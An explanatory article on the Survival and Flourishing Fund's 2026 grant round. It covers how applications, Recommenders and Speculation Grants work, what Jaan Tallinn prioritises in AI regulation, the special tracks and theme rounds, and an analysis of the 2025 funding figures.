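# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant round

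## The 2026 round: who pays, who decides and who could apply

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants to groups concerned with "the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life". It collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them and recommends to donors how much each applicant should get. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In early 2026 SFF announced a round in which it expected to distribute $20–40 million. The main deadline was 22 April.

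Much of this money goes to people who work on existential risk from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny with no way out would count even if nobody died, but a pandemic that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

### The organisations and the people

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs a process that helps other people decide where to spend their money, unlike an endowed foundation, which spends its own. In its general guidance to applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants.

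The line was less sharp at the beginning. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded that charity, set SFF up with Tallinn's support. With its own money to give, SFF looked much like a small foundation. All the grants it lists for 2019 came from its donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that makes grants the account holder recommends. From 2020 on, SFF also lists individual donors as the source of grants, chiefly Tallinn and, in some rounds, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds for every year from 2019 to 2025.

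Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is a separate body, despite its similar name. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its owners. Its main client is Tallinn. SFC develops the software the evaluators use, helps organise the rounds, and pays the grants that go to companies. Its chief executive is Ethan Ashkie, a software engineer.

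A round's Funder is the donor whose money it distributes. In the spring, SFF announced one Funder for 2026, Tallinn, and published his philanthropic priorities as guidance to applicants. But by November, SFF was crediting many of the round's grants jointly to Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Recommenders, rather than the Funder, evaluate the applications. SFF invites them to serve for one round, choosing from a list of candidates that it draws up with the Funder, and the group changes from round to round. SFF planned for twelve Recommenders in the 2026 Main Round, the same number that the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives for the year before. The Funder's priorities guide the Recommenders but do not bind them, and SFF says they will sometimes support work outside those priorities. Each Recommender states how valuable money would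 be to each applicant, and a procedure called the S-Process (short for "simulation process") turns these judgements and the Funder's into recommended sums.

Speculators act before the Recommenders do. They are trusted people, chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, and each has a budget for approving grants before the round is decided. These Speculation Grants also guarantee the applicant a place in the round. Tallinn therefore helps choose both the people who let applications in and the people who judge them.

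### The budget

The $20–40 million was the sum of six smaller estimates. SFF split its Main Round into three tracks, each with its own Recommenders and budget, and added three theme rounds, each for a single cause.

| Part | Estimate | Application deadline | Results expected | Payment expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | 22 April 2026 | September 2026 | by end of 2026 |
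| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | 22 April 2026 | September 2026 | by end of 2026 |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | 22 April 2026 | September 2026 | by end of 2026 |
| **Main Round, all tracks** | **$14–28 million** | | | |
| Climate Change | $2–4 million | 10 June 2026 | by end of November 2026 | by end of March 2027 |
| Animal Welfare | $2–4 million | 24 June 2026 | by end of November 2026 | by end of March 2027 |
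| Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment | $2–4 million | 8 July 2026 | by end of November 2026 | by end of March 2027 |
| **Theme rounds together** | **$6–12 million** | | | |
| **Everything** | **$20–40 million** | | | |

Some of the total is for work other than AI safety. The theme rounds account for 30 per cent of it at either end of the range. SFF said it was particularly interested in climate and animal projects that involve AI, but it also invited applications on carbon capture, ecosystem restoration, alternative proteins and communication between species. A project in any of these areas could win a grant without involving AI.

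Main Rounds also fund causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity, with the rest spread over other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. If the 2026 Main Round had kept to its estimate and to the same proportions, roughly $12–24 million would have gone to AI. That is a good deal less than the headline suggests, and some of it would have paid for AI work that few people would call safety research.

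SFF put the final total for the Main Round alone at $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range.

The Freedom and Fairness tracks, which SFF created in 2024, shared one pool of applications with the Main Track. Applicants could flag a proposal for the Freedom or Fairness Recommenders, but every application with a guaranteed place went before the Recommenders of all three tracks anyway. Each theme round had its own pool and required an additional form. Only that round's Recommenders, who had expertise in the cause, reviewed its applications. A Speculator who thought a Main Round proposal stood a better chance in a theme round could send it there.

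### The calendar

SFF had announced the round by 4 March 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026), last updated that day, directs applicants to the 2026 instructions. Anyone who saw the announcement by then had at least seven weeks before the Main Round closed.

Each deadline fell one second before midnight, Pacific time. Speculators had two more weeks to approve an early grant that would still count for the round: until 6 May for the Main Round, 24 June for Climate Change, 8 July for Animal Welfare and 22 July for Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment. The two sets of dates are easy to confuse because 24 June was also the deadline for animal welfare applications. Some outside grant listings gave the Speculators' dates as the application deadlines for the theme rounds. The dates in the table above come from SFF.

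SFF accepts applications all year. An application that missed its deadline moved automatically to the next round, whenever SFF announced one, and could still receive a Speculation Grant in the meantime.

### Who could apply

SFF accepted applications from charities, projects sponsored by a charity, and companies, but not from individuals applying on their own.

The middle category relies on fiscal sponsorship. A small research group often has no legal existence, and registering a charity takes time and money. But a donor who wants to give through charitable channels needs a charity to receive the money. So the group signs an agreement with an existing charity, the fiscal sponsor, which receives the grant, takes legal responsibility for how the group spends it, and usually keeps a small percentage as a fee. SFF's list of 2026 grants has many examples. The money for AI Safety Camp, a programme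 that brings newcomers into AI safety, goes to a charity called Ashgro, which also receives grants for several other projects on the list. Individual researchers can use a sponsor too. James Payor's work on the foundations of formal verification has a grant through the Good Forever Foundation.

SFF required the sponsorship agreement to be in place before the application went in, so a researcher who found the round in mid-April and had no sponsor was probably too late. The rule dates from SFF's beginnings. An early forum post, *Survival and Flourishing Fund applications closing in 3 days*, told applicants for a round of $1–2 million that they would have to belong to a charity, start one or find one to sponsor them. SFF could support only charities then, and added companies later.

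A company had to be incorporated already and have a bank account in its own name. SFF decided case by case whether to fund a company through an investment or a "non-dilutive" grant, for which the company gives up no shares. Large organisations and universities could submit several applications if each came from a distinct lab or project with its own plan for impact.

Location mattered much more for companies than for charities. SFF can recommend grants to charities in any country except those that the United States treats as foreign adversaries. It says it can recommend funding to companies "only in the US, UK, Canada, and Australia", but then adds that it may be able to fund companies elsewhere, perhaps with stricter commitments to open-source development or other legal restrictions, so that the spending satisfies US charity law. SFF repeats both statements in its general guidance, so the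 second is not a mistake. SFF probably means that it normally funds companies in those four countries and makes exceptions on stricter terms. A start-up in Berlin could therefore apply, but it could not know in advance whether its location would rule it out. The guidance would be clearer if SFF stated the exception as part of the rule.

By default, grantees must also release all the intellectual property that comes out of the grant. Writing must carry a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse it with credit, and software must carry the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which let anyone use, change and sell it. This is little burden for an academic group, whose work is meant to be published, but it could be a serious one for a company whose only asset is its code. SFF allows exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, and gives the example of designing components that reveal whether somebody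 has tampered with a device. An attacker who had the plans might learn how to get round them.

### From form to payment

For example, four researchers in Prague might read SFF's announcement in March and want a year's salaries to study how AI models conceal their reasoning. With no charity or company, they would first need to find a fiscal sponsor and sign an agreement with it.

By 22 April they fill in SFF's application form, which is the same for every track. They then get an automatic email with an application number and a link for correcting their answers. The form also counts as their application for a Speculation Grant. On 2 May a Speculator who knows the subject approves a modest sum. Because this happens before 6 May, the group is guaranteed a place in the Main Round. The early money should reach the sponsor within about a month, although checks by the charity that holds the donor's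 account can add one to three months.

Over the summer, the twelve Recommenders look at the proposal. SFF requires them to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they choose which ones to study closely, so one Recommender may spend hours on the Prague group's proposal and another only a few minutes. The Recommenders enter their judgements in SFC's software and can revise them until the end of their final meeting. The S-Process then produces a recommended sum for each applicant.

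SFF plans to publish the results and write to the group in September. Part of the award may be a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors also give. The rest goes to the sponsor before the end of the year, and the sponsor pays the researchers. If the four researchers had founded a company instead, SFC would have paid any grant directly, after a review with background checks that can take one to three months.

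From then on, SFF asks for no reports and generally does not follow what grantees do, though whoever pays the grant may set their own requirements. If the Recommenders had turned the group down, SFF would not have told it why, since only applicants who receive a recommendation get feedback. The group could have submitted a new application in the next round, and mostly different people would have read it.

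## What the money is meant for

SFF's mission could cover almost any good cause, so Tallinn's published priorities are a better guide for applicants to what a round is likely to fund. The Freedom and Fairness tracks and the theme rounds widen the range of work that can be funded.

### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn wants governments to restrict AI development, and his 2025 priorities included six kinds of restriction. The table explains them in general terms because the details would depend on how a government wrote the law.

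| Restriction | What it would do | Projects it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre certification | Make operators of large data centres prove that they follow safety rules | Inspection methods; hardware that reveals tampering |
| Speed limits | Hold back the pace of AI, for instance by capping the computing power used in training | Ways to measure computing power; research on where to set the cap |
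| Liability laws | Make developers pay for the harm their systems cause | Legal research, draft bills, lawsuits |
| Labelling requirements | Tell people when they are dealing with AI or its products | Watermarks, technical standards, consumer campaigns |
| Veto committees | Let a panel block a dangerous training run | Designs and trials for such panels |
| Global off-switch | Let governments halt AI development everywhere | Draft treaties, chip tracking, shutdown plans |

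Tallinn said in 2025 that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, which others were drafting at the time. Applicants in 2026 may therefore have read a somewhat different version.

Some of these restrictions depend on others. A legal cap on the computing power used to train a model won't stop a company that secretly fills a warehouse with 50,000 chips unless inspectors can find the warehouse. A veto committee cannot block a training run it doesn't know about, and an off-switch that misses one large data centre may put that centre's owner in the lead. Certification would help supply the missing information. Liability and labelling laws are easier to start with, because one country can pass them alone, but they do less to stop a developer who is willing to take the risk.

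Tallinn's caution comes partly from his first career. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a conversation at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, he says programming taught him humility about what he knows. Programmers regularly find that code they were sure of does not work. They can usually fix it after release, but they might not be able to fix an AI system capable enough to resist correction.

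He also sees the adoption of AI as a process of delegation, which he discusses in *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. A hospital that lets software order its bandages has delegated a small decision. If companies let software set their strategy and governments let it run their defences, people may be unable to take those decisions back. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, because a company that refuses to delegate may lose business to one that does.

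Tallinn also doubts that investors will hold the industry back. He has backed many technology start-ups, including the AI company Anthropic, and he says that outside AI he cannot remember anyone worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good. He thinks this is the main reason investors and technologists tend to dismiss existential risk from AI. From experience, they expect new technology to be good on balance, and they are slow to treat AI as an exception.

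In March 2023 Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading laboratory agreed. A company that pauses voluntarily has to trust its rivals to do the same, whereas a law can bind them all. That is a good reason to prefer the legal restrictions on Tallinn's list to another appeal for restraint.

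People can support an off-switch without believing that AI development should stop now, because they might want governments to be able to halt it after a serious accident. The monitoring that an off-switch requires would also help governments enforce milder rules.

Some people who share Tallinn's fears think his list is too gentle. One critic told him in 2025 that companies would find loopholes in such complicated rules. The critic also said that supposedly independent boards and committees had repeatedly failed to restrain AI developers, and that a veto committee would do no better. The critic would rather fund coalitions that fight the construction of specific data centres, where local residents and environmental groups are already organising. Tallinn thanked the critic and passed the comments on to the people revising the list.

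The critic is right to be wary of committees, which can block only what developers disclose and the law lets them block. But a local campaign has a weakness too, because a company that loses a planning dispute in one county can build in the next.

Tallinn also admits that it is often unclear whether a project will do good or harm. This problem affects almost every grant in the field, and he says the Recommenders discuss it repeatedly. Research that makes an AI model easier to control may also make it easier to sell, which helps fund the next, more dangerous model. Restrictions on development are less likely to have this effect, though a badly written one could push training into countries with weaker rules.

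Several of the 2026 grants fit the list well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of grants lists about $600,000 for TamperSec, a company working on hardware security for AI verification. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology can receive about $1 million, part of it only if other donors give. The round also funded the more direct pressure that Tallinn's critic wanted, with about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Roughly two-thirds of that apparently comes from Tallinn. PauseAI Global was not on the fund's published list of recommendations for 2025.

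Other grants have little to do with restricting AI. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which pays for research on ageing, can receive about $1.36 million. The Center for Open Science, which promotes transparent research methods, has about $408,000. Most of the money for both seems to come from Moskovitz, so these grants are weaker evidence of Tallinn's priorities than their size suggests. Applicants who tailored their proposals to Tallinn in the spring could not have known that a second donor would fund so much of the round.

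### Freedom and fairness

The Freedom and Fairness tracks support two values that SFF thought an ordinary panel might neglect. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated a budget of $1–3 million for each track. The estimates had grown by 2026, but the objectives had not changed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund argues that a panel seeking agreement between left and right may leave out values championed mainly by one side, even if everyone would benefit from them. It therefore uses separate tracks, giving each value its own reviewers, chosen because they hold that value. It says it does not mean to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

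By SFF's definition, a society is free when people can pursue their own goals, alone or in groups, without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The Freedom Track is for projects that keep AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or anywhere else. In the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, it has three objectives:

- to protect freedom of speech in a meaningful form, bearing in mind that speech achieves little if nobody has the attention to hear it;
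- to preserve other liberties, such as privacy, private property and freedom of association (SFF refers here to the basic liberties of the political philosopher John Rawls, which also include the right to vote and freedom of conscience);
- to maintain the sovereignty of separate, self-governing territories, so that humanity can try different ways of regulating technology, provided that they respect human rights and do not harm other territories.

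A society is fair, in SFF's terms, when morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life. Where someone was born would be such a fact. The Fairness Track is for projects that use AI to empower the disempowered, and it has four objectives:

- to give the "global majority", roughly the people of Africa, Asia and Latin America, more say over the uses, risks and benefits of AI;
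- to anticipate, understand and resist monopolistic practices in the development and control of advanced AI;
- to prevent conflicts and abuses of power that arise from unfair discrimination;
- to include a wider range of people in the governance of AI, in access to it and in the benefits of AI services.

The third freedom objective, which would let each territory regulate technology in its own way, is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's global off-switch, which could halt AI everywhere. SFF's proviso about harm to other territories offers a way to reconcile them, since an AI disaster would cross borders. But people who disagree about how likely such a disaster is will also disagree about how much sovereignty the proviso leaves each territory.

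If a single company supplied excellent AI to everyone on Earth at the same low price, access would be equal, but people would not be free, because the company could cut off anybody it disliked. With fifty competing companies, none of them very powerful, nobody would be oppressed. But if all their products worked badly in Swahili, a person born in Tanzania would get worse AI than one born in Texas.

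Actual projects are harder to assign to a single track. Suppose a group wants governments to build a public computing centre so that universities and small companies don't have to rent computing power from a few technology giants. A Fairness Recommender would probably like it for widening access. A Freedom Recommender might also like it as a check on corporate power, but would want to know whether officials could use the centre to favour their friends or spy on its users. With good safeguards, the project could get money from either track.

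SFF's list of 2026 grants includes $250,000 to Pronomos Capital Management for education and advocacy on behalf of self-governing jurisdictions, and for finding ways to reduce poverty inside them. The first purpose matches the freedom objective on sovereignty, while the second sounds like a project for the disempowered. One set of reviewers would judge the grant by whether the new jurisdictions could really make their own rules, and the other by whether poor people who lived there were better off.

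### What the tracks did in 2025

The 2025 results give the best evidence on whether the tracks affect where money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its totals in two ways. The first shows which Recommenders allotted the money.

| Recommenders | Estimate | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
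| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no separate estimate | $3.58 million |

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated evaluator that averages the judgements of all the real ones.

The second breakdown goes by the box that applicants ticked.

| Applications marked for | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Neither special track | $18.91 million |
| Both freedom and fairness | $10.71 million |
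| Fairness only | $3.60 million |
| Freedom only | $1.11 million |

The Freedom Recommenders allotted about three and a half times the top of their estimate, but at most 8 per cent of that money went to applicants who had marked their projects for freedom alone. Applications marked for freedom, with or without fairness, received $11.82 million in total, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Recommenders' money went to applicants who had not ticked the freedom box. The true figure is probably much higher.

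The Freedom Recommenders' largest grants included about $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of advanced AI, and $1 million for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. If this work counts as a defence of freedom because an AI takeover would end everyone's, then almost any AI safety project would qualify, and the track would not differ much from the Main Track.

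The Fairness Recommenders gave out less than the low end of their estimated range. Applicants who marked their projects for fairness alone received twice as much as those Recommenders allotted in total, so at least half of that money came from other sources. SFF said that Recommenders "crossed track boundaries substantially", which made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful.

The most likely explanation is that the funding depended more on who the Recommenders were than on the subjects. In the S-Process, Tallinn specifies how much he values deferring to each Recommender. If he valued the judgement of the three Freedom Recommenders highly, they would have had a lot of money to allocate, whatever they chose to support.

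Still, the separate tracks probably made a difference to some applicants. In 2025 the Fairness Recommenders supported three applicants that the Main and Freedom Recommenders did not: the AI & Democracy Foundation ($195,000), a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University ($170,000) and a Berkeley collaboration on AI policy ($141,000). These grants totalled $506,000, more than a quarter of what the Fairness Recommenders allotted. Without a Fairness Track, the three might well have received nothing. SFF hoped the tracks would work this way, but the effect was small in a round of more than $34 million.

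The 2026 estimates of $2–4 million for each special track were rough forecasts of what that track's three Recommenders would give out. They neither reserved money for a cause nor capped what it could receive. A group working on free speech could win money from the Main Track, and a group working on ordinary AI safety could win it from the Freedom Track. SFF's list of 2026 grants has no track labels, so it doesn't show how much each set of Recommenders allotted.

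The 2025 totals also cannot show that marking a project for both values helped applicants without the number and size of the applications in each group. The total for projects marked for both, $10.71 million, may be high because more applicants ticked both boxes, or because larger organisations did.

### The theme rounds

SFF said it wanted all three theme rounds to support a wider range of organisations and causes, including work that earlier rounds might have passed over, because it believes that a good future depends on "an ethos of compassion and humanity". It published the three announcements as preliminary versions and asked for comments, especially from applicants and possible Recommenders.

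The theme rounds did not introduce entirely new causes. By mid-November the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced results only for the Main Round, but its list of 2026 grants already included about $111,000 for the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication. That grant probably came from the Main Round, where such a project had to compete with AI safety groups before Recommenders who mostly knew other subjects. A theme round offered it specialist reviewers and a budget for its own cause.

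The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains its climate round by saying that AI's effect on the environment is tiny globally now but could grow much larger, for good or ill. AI might speed up the spread of carbon-neutral energy, but it might also increase the demand for energy. SFF chose to focus on carbon emissions because they are easy to measure and their effects are already visible.

It is easier to tell whether a grant has worked when its results can be measured, but that does not show that the next few million dollars will do more good on climate change than elsewhere. Governments and other donors already spend far more on climate change than SFF could. The round probably has its best chance of making a difference where AI and energy meet, because SFF's evaluators and applicants know more about AI than most climate donors do.

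### Can enhanced humans keep pace with AI?

SFF made a much bolder argument for the Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment round. It began with clothing, wheels, antibiotics, paper and eyeglasses, all familiar things that let people improve their own bodies and minds.

1. If humanity is not careful, AI could entirely replace the human species.
2. The demand for intelligence is enormous and will last, because people need intelligence to cure diseases and improve their lives.
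3. Enhancement, especially of intelligence, offers humans a way to keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically.
4. Research on enhancement therefore helps humanity to go on thriving.

For the first premise, SFF points to a one-sentence public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field signed it. They agreed that AI might kill everyone, without specifying how. That matters for SFF's argument because enhancement helps most if the danger is that AI will outmatch human abilities. If a terrorist used AI to design a deadly virus, cleverer scientists might find a vaccine sooner, but the virus could kill them too.

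The second premise is hard to dispute. It also explains why telling people to do without AI might not work, because they want what intelligence can provide. But a patient who wants a cure does not much care whether a person or a machine finds it. Demand will go to whatever source is quicker and cheaper, and in 2026 that is increasingly AI.

The third premise is the weakest because biology is slow. A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen for high intelligence could start a research career in about 2050. Drugs and brain implants for adults could arrive sooner, but they need years of trials, and no existing treatment turns an ordinary scientist into a great one. Meanwhile, AI companies released stronger models every few months in 2026, and AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

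Suppose a new treatment makes researchers four times as productive, while the productivity of AI doubles every year. AI would match that gain in two years. To keep pace, scientists would have to find another treatment just as powerful every two years and get it to people in time.

Defenders of the round can reasonably reply that governments could slow AI down, as Tallinn wants them to, and that enhancement research might then have decades to produce results. Enhancement would also offer another way to meet the demand for intelligence, which could make limits on AI easier to maintain. And enhanced people would not have to match AI at everything, because a few hundred researchers with far greater ability than anyone has today might be enough to work out how to build AI safely.

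This reply makes the round much more reasonable, but it also makes enhancement depend on a slowdown. If AI keeps advancing at its 2026 pace, grants that SFF expects to reach researchers by March 2027 are very unlikely to produce people who can keep up. Even with a slowdown, some of the enhanced researchers might use their abilities to build more powerful AI.

SFF invited philosophical research as well as technical work, and asked what ethical rules should guide enhancement. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, had already disagreed about a grant in a neighbouring field. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. Such eggs could help infertile couples, and could also give parents many more embryos to choose from. At least two Recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation.

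### Will AI copy how we treat animals?

SFF gave two arguments for the animal welfare round. The first is unrelated to AI and follows directly from SFF's mission. SFF is highly confident that animals are sentient, and it thinks people should treat other sentient beings with the compassion and justice they want for themselves.

SFF's second argument is that the moral ideas people adopt now may shape the values of future AI systems through norms, laws and training objectives. How humans treat animals today could then influence how AI treats all sentient beings, including humans.

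AI models learn from what people write, and developers decide which behaviour to reward, so projects can influence how AI behaves, though some do so much more directly than others. If a campaign persuades a supermarket to stop selling eggs from caged hens, many hens will live better lives, but the text that models learn from will hardly change. A group that works on how AI models are trained can influence them far more directly. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which tries to make AI more compassionate towards animals and other sentient beings, has about $457,000 on SFF's 2026 list.

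Supporters of the broader claim could answer that laws and customs shape developers too, and that people who grew up in a society that protected animals might think it natural to build the same concern into their models. That is plausible, but such changes usually take decades, and developers are making choices about their models now. The argument about AI therefore supports work on the models themselves much better than it supports the alternative proteins and farming technology that SFF also invited, though the suffering of animals is reason enough to fund those.

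## Speculation Grants: the early money that admits an applicant

A Speculation Grant reaches an applicant months before the round ends and is also the normal way into the round. The programme began as a source of fast money. In 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers, called Speculators, and gave them a combined $4 million or so for urgent grants to charities. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million.

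### How a request becomes a grant

The shared application form asks why the applicant needs money quickly. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post about that year's round, one of the Recommenders complained that applicants had to answer this question even if they were in no hurry. SFC replied that applicants could leave it blank.

Any Speculator can then take up the request and decide on it without anyone else's agreement, though SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators what they have decided. Approval can come within a week, but SFF sets no time limit, and a Speculator may wait until after the application deadline to see who else has applied.

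A Speculator who dislikes a proposal takes no action on it. Once two weeks have passed since the deadline, SFF notifies applicants who have not received a Speculation Grant. A Speculator can still approve one of their requests later, which would admit the applicant to the next round, but SFF says this is unlikely and that a new application is more likely to get attention.

The early money counts towards whatever the round recommends. If an applicant has already received Y dollars and the round recommends a total of Z, the further payment is max(0, Z − Y). Suppose the four researchers in Prague got $60,000 in May. If the round recommends $200,000, they receive another $140,000. If it recommends $40,000, they receive nothing more, but they keep the $60,000.

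### How Speculators get their budgets back

*SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that when a Speculator approves a grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts it from that person's budget and records an "impact future", a non-binding plan to adjust the budget once the Recommenders have judged the grant. Speculators never own the money in their budgets, which are spreadsheet entries showing how much of SFF's giving each person can direct.

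At the end of the round, SFF runs the S-Process software in a special mode that scores each early grant in "first dollars". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1 and the others count for less, so a grant of $60,000 scores less than $60,000. Tallinn then chooses a total for restocking the budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the scores:

budget returned = score of the grant × (Tallinn's total ÷ combined score of all early grants)

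Suppose the Prague group's Speculator started with a typical budget of $400,000 and had $340,000 left after the grant. Based on the Recommenders' judgements, the grant's score is $42,000. Suppose also that the round's early grants total $6 million, their scores total $4 million, and Tallinn puts up $8 million. The Speculator then gets back $2 for each dollar of the grant's score, or $84,000, and ends with $424,000.

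| Score of the $60,000 grant | Budget returned | Speculator's new budget |
|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | $84,000 | $424,000 |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | $400,000 |
| $12,000 | $24,000 | $364,000 |

The programme grows in this example because Tallinn puts in $8 million to replace $6 million. If he had put in only $4 million, each first dollar would have earned back $1, and even the Speculator with the $42,000 score would have finished with a smaller budget than they started with. Speculators also compete with each other, because once Tallinn has fixed the total, one Speculator's grants earn back more if the others' grants score badly.

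### Is predicting the Recommenders the same as finding good projects?

A Speculator who wants a bigger budget should fund whatever the next panel of Recommenders will value. If the Recommenders are good judges, that will often mean funding good projects. Speculators also have a reason to investigate an applicant before approving a grant, which they might not have if SFF refilled every budget automatically.

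SFF settles the budgets when the round ends, usually long before anyone can tell whether a project has worked. A Speculator who loses budget by backing a project the Recommenders disliked will not get it back if the project later succeeds. Settling by results would be fairer, but it might take ten years, and in AI safety people might still disagree about what the results were.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the applicant needed that particular Speculator. A Speculator can earn a high score by funding a well-known organisation that any of the 40 would have approved. An unknown group may depend entirely on one person noticing it, but funding it is riskier for a Speculator who wants to protect their budget. Speculators who share the Recommenders' tastes will tend to gain budget over time, and therefore more say over who enters the next round.

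Five of the nine Recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators. When SFF scores a Speculator's grants, it excludes any judgements that person made as a Recommender. This prevents Speculators from using their own recommendations to raise their scores, but it cannot stop a small group of people from thinking alike.

SFF does not require Speculators to maximise their budgets, and says they may spend some or all of the money on projects that the Recommenders are unlikely to favour. Several people appear to have used this freedom in the earliest grants, which included $30,000 for a mathematics club in Eugene, Oregon, and $20,000 for the Cave Exploration Society. SFF warned at the time that individuals had chosen the grants and that some might not fit its own long-term vision.

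### What the 95 per cent figure means

In its 2026 instructions, the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant". That figure excludes applications that never reached the Recommenders, most of which Speculators had passed over, so it is not an approval rate. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, wrongly said that the grant was "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants".

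Suppose 1,000 groups apply, Speculators approve 190 of them, and ten others get in by another route. The Recommenders then evaluate 200 applications, and 95 per cent of those have a Speculation Grant, although only 19 per cent of all applicants got one. If only 250 groups had applied and the same 200 had got in, the approval rate would have been 76 per cent, but SFF's figure would still be 95 per cent.

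The true rate is unknown, because SFF does not appear to publish the number of applications it receives. In its reply to the critical Recommender, SFC said that about 120 proposals went before the Recommenders in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender in both years and is also a Speculator, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that there were more than 200 in 2026, after SFF had filtered out applications without an initial endorsement.

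SFF's 2025 announcement lists 88 recommendations, so roughly three-quarters of the proposals that reached the Recommenders succeeded. For 2026, SFF lists about 115, more than half of the proposals at that stage. An applicant who gets past the Speculators therefore has good odds. If SFF turns away most of its applicants, it must do so at the first stage, where one person's interest is enough to advance a proposal and nobody has to give a reason for ignoring it.

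The other route is whitelisting, in which a Recommender adds an application that has no Speculation Grant. The applicant must have met the round's deadline, and a Recommender cannot whitelist an application from an earlier round. SFF says whitelisting is rare, since Recommenders have little time to look for overlooked proposals.

Six of the 88 recommendations in 2025 show no early grant. Two went to organisations that had received early money for a different project. The other four were for the Civic AI Security Program ($600,000), the whistleblower support group OAISIS ($251,000), the Center on Long-Term Risk ($200,000) and Compassion in Machine Learning ($83,000). SFF does not say how these four were admitted, but whitelisting is the most likely explanation. Applicants passed over by every Speculator are usually out of that round, though a few evidently still won large sums.

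### The early grants of 2025

By the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 results, it had paid out $6.15 million of the $34.33 million it was recommending, or about 18 per cent. Speculators had approved another $0.93 million that recipients were still waiting for, most of it on condition that they also raise money from other donors. A further $0.59 million had gone to organisations whose early grants were larger than what the round later recommended for them.

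Eighty-two of the recommended projects had early grants, worth $7.67 million in total. More than half of these grants were for $40,000 or less, and 20 were for $20,000 or less. The Future Society, which works on AI governance, got $10,000 early and a total recommendation of $336,000. PIBBSS got $20,000 early and ended with just over $1 million. An organisation of that size is unlikely to have needed $20,000 urgently. Grants like these probably helped applicants much more by admitting them to the round than by funding their work. Small grants also suit Speculators, because they use little of the budget and the first dollars an applicant receives tend to score highest.

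A few applicants received more in Speculation Grants than the round later recommended. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, had received $433,911 before the round recommended $289,000. Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety laws, had received $520,000 before the round recommended $383,000. Neither had to return the difference.

The Recommenders were comparing each extra dollar with what it could do elsewhere, so a recommendation of $289,000 means that they preferred to spend the next dollar on something else. It doesn't follow that they thought either organisation was bad, and they also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's separate political arm. An organisation's needs can also change between spring and autumn, for instance if another donor steps in, and early money may have been worth more to it than the same amount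 six months later.

The gap could also come from poor coordination between Speculators. Both early grants were larger than a typical Speculator's whole budget, so more than one person probably contributed. Two Speculators might each make a sensible grant of $250,000 and together give more than either would have given alone. Or the Speculators may have been more enthusiastic than the Recommenders. SFF has not published its reasons in either case, and the grant amounts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

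An early grant larger than the recommended amount also did not ruin an applicant's chances the following year. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, received an early grant of $40,000 in 2025, when its recommendation was $30,000. In 2026 it could receive up to $673,000, and the Center for AI Safety could receive up to $492,000.

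The $0.59 million understates how much Speculators spent on projects that the Recommenders valued less than the Speculators did. Seven organisations on the 2025 list had early grants larger than their recommendations, and the differences add up to the entire $0.59 million. The figure therefore seems to leave out every applicant that got an early grant but no recommendation. There may have been about 30 of these. If they received about $40,000 each, they would add $1.2 million, though this is a rough guess.

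### Fast money and the people who control it

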